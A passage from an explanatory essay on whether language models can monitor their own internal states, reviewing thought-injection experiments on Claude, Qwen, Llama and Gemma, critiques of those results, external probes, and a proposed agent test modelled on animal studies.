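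2. Tell the model that a researcher may insert "thoughts" into its activations, and ask whether it detects one and what it is about.
3. On some trials, add the pattern to the activations at one layer as the model processes the question and writes its answer. On others, add nothing.

The most successful model, Claude Opus 4.1, reported an inserted thought and named it correctly on about 20% of trials when the thought was inserted at the best layer and strength. The released Claude models gave no false alarms in 100 trials with nothing inserted.

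Asking a model whether a thought has been inserted tells us more about self-monitoring than asking what the thought is. A model with an artificially strong tendency to write "love" will probably write "love" when asked what it is thinking about, without registering that anything is odd. To answer "yes" when asked about an insertion, it has to use the fact that something has changed. Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the model reported the insertion before naming the concept, so that it couldn't have inferred the thought from its own words. Inserting the same patterns did not make the model answer "yes" to unrelated questions whose answer was no.

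Lindsey also tested for self-monitoring without mentioning inserted thoughts. The researchers showed the model a sentence, forced its reply to be an unrelated word such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say that. It normally replied that the word was an accident. If they had inserted the pattern for *bread* into its activations before the forced word, it more often accepted the word as intended, and sometimes made up a reason for it. This suggests that the model checks its words against its own earlier activity. A consistency check could do this, much as the hunting bird could compare the worm it imagines with the dog it sees.

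Researchers have since repeated the main experiment on models whose workings are public. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) tested 821 concepts on two very large models. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) looked for the mechanism inside a smaller model, Google's Gemma 3 27B. For Qwen and Llama, the table gives the highest rate at any layer.

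| Model | Reported an inserted thought | Also named it correctly | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | at least 20% | about 20% | 0 in 100 |
| Qwen3-235B | up to 54% | up to 14% | 0 in 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | up to 32% | up to 13% | 0 in 50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11% | 5% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B, tendency to refuse removed | 64% | 24% | 7% |

The big difference between the first two columns suggests that the models often detected that something had happened without identifying what it was. When Qwen named the wrong concept, it said "apple" three-quarters of the time, whichever concept the researchers had inserted. Showing it the right word beforehand improved its naming more than its detection. Lederman and Mahowald compare this with people who notice that something odd has affected them and then make up an explanation.

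Qwen's reports also need some discounting. At one setting where it did well, it also answered "yes" on 29% of trials when asked whether it felt as though it had hands, and on 16% when asked whether Donald Trump was inserting thoughts into a cow. It answered "yes" to the real question more often than to either of these, so the insertion had an effect beyond a general tendency to agree, but some of its correct reports probably came from that tendency rather than from detecting the insertion.

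Macar and colleagues traced the detection of inserted thoughts in Gemma to two groups of components, one later in the network than the other. The later group promotes the answer "no". The earlier group responds to many kinds of disturbance and suppresses the later group, which lets the model answer "yes". Before the training that turns the network into an assistant, this mechanism was absent, and the model claimed to detect a thought about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. Experiments on another model traced the ability to training on pairs of better and worse answers, not to imitation of good answers. Nobody had trained these models to detect inserted thoughts, so the mechanism must have developed as a by-product of something else.

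### Is it about the model's own activity?

The early components monitor the network's activity in the broad sense. They might also amount to a higher-order representation, or they might just respond to anything unusual. One way to tell is to ask when the model's report would be mistaken. If the model is detecting changes to its activations, it should not report a change when a strange text has merely made them unusual.

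Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B had both appeared to detect inserted thoughts. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added trials in which they inserted nothing but began the text with a statement that the model was obsessed with some concept. The models often reported an inserted thought on these trials too. Even when offered "the text was manipulated" as a third answer, they couldn't reliably tell an inserted thought from manipulated text. Their earlier success could therefore have come from a general sensitivity to irregularity.

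This is strong evidence against taking the reports at face value. It is weaker evidence that the models do no self-monitoring, because a system could represent its own state as strange without representing whether a text or a researcher had caused it, just as people with a headache often don't know its cause. Singh and colleagues accept this, and add that even a model that distinguished the two causes might not represent its own states. A rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever a number passed a threshold would also give the right answers. They think behaviour alone can't settle the question, and that researchers will have to show how the mechanism inside the model is organised. The components in Gemma are a first step, but so far they look more like the threshold rule than a description of the model's own thoughts.

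Controlling one's own states is a further ability. Lindsey found that Claude models represented the word "aquariums" more strongly while copying an unrelated sentence if they were told to think about aquariums than if they were told not to, but both instructions named the word. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) hid the target, as experimenters do when they train people to change their own brain activity. A model had to write the same sentence 50 times and try to raise the score it received after each attempt. The score depended on how positive the sentence seemed in the model's activations, or on a similar feature. Four models showed no reliable control. In one set of results, the activations drifted in the positive direction whether the score rewarded this, punished it or was random, so the drift would have looked like learning if the researchers had only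 tested scores that rewarded it.

### Instruments that read a model from outside

Researchers can often learn more about a model's internal state than its answers reveal. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) gave a model nine short sentences, disturbed its activations during one of them, and asked it which one. They also trained a *probe*, a simple statistical classifier outside the model, to identify the sentence from the activations just before the model replied. Early in training, the probe was right 98% of the time and the model 11%, no better than guessing. By the end of the first main phases of training, before it was trained as an assistant, the model was right 90% of the time and the probe 99%.

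Early on, the model's internal state contained the answer, but the model couldn't use that state to respond correctly. This is Perner's distinction between being in a state and knowing that one is in it. The probe did better than chance even on an untrained network with random weights, so a network can contain a readable trace of the disturbance without monitoring itself. The model's later success shows that it had learned to use some trace, though not necessarily the one the probe used. That trace may have been easy to find, in which case the result is little evidence of whether the model could report its reasons for a decision.

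Other tools turn activations into text. One method, which Lindsey describes, copies activations from one text into another that asks for a summary, and the model then writes out what the activations seem to contain. Although the model produces the words, it hasn't monitored itself, because the researcher chose the activations, moved them and asked for the translation. Similarly, a vet may learn from a brain scan that a fox sees badly in one eye, but that doesn't mean the fox has noticed. These tools could be very useful for checking what a model is doing, but their accuracy should not count as evidence that the model can check for itself.

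### Which lessons from animals carry over

The most useful lesson from animals is to change how well a process works while leaving the scene unchanged. An experimenter could adapt the dazzled-fox test for the agent with the settings file. Suppose the file contains the line "port = 8080", and the log keeps its full text. As the model processes that line, the experimenter disturbs its activations just enough that it gets the port number wrong more often. On other trials, the experimenter applies the same amount of disturbance to an irrelevant line, such as the copyright notice. If the agent is following a fixed rule, reading the log as text or reopening files out of general habit, it should behave the same way in both cases. If it monitors how well it has processed what it needs, it should reopen the file more often when the port line was disturbed.

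A third kind of trial would address the objection about general irregularity. The activations are left alone, but the file itself has a damaged line, "port = 8?80". Reopening the file would not help, so the agent should ask the user. An agent that reopened the file when its activations had been altered, and asked the user when the file was damaged, would be distinguishing a problem in its own processing from a problem in the world. The models that confused inserted thoughts with odd instructions would probably do badly at this, but they date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones might do better.

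Other precautions from the animal tests need changing. Testing each subject only once offers much less protection with a language model, because its training text may have described the experiment. The experimenter therefore needs a task that the training text could not have described. Arguments from common ancestry don't apply to language models, which write like people because they were trained on what people wrote.

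Models are far easier to study than worms in one respect, because an experimenter can restart a model from exactly the same point as often as necessary, changing one number each time. Nobody can return a worm to the state it was in before it turned, so it took well over a thousand worms to show that their apparent decisions to give up could be chance. But the results from models vary a great deal with the wording of the question. When Lindsey asked Claude Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining that thoughts might be inserted, only 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had detected one.
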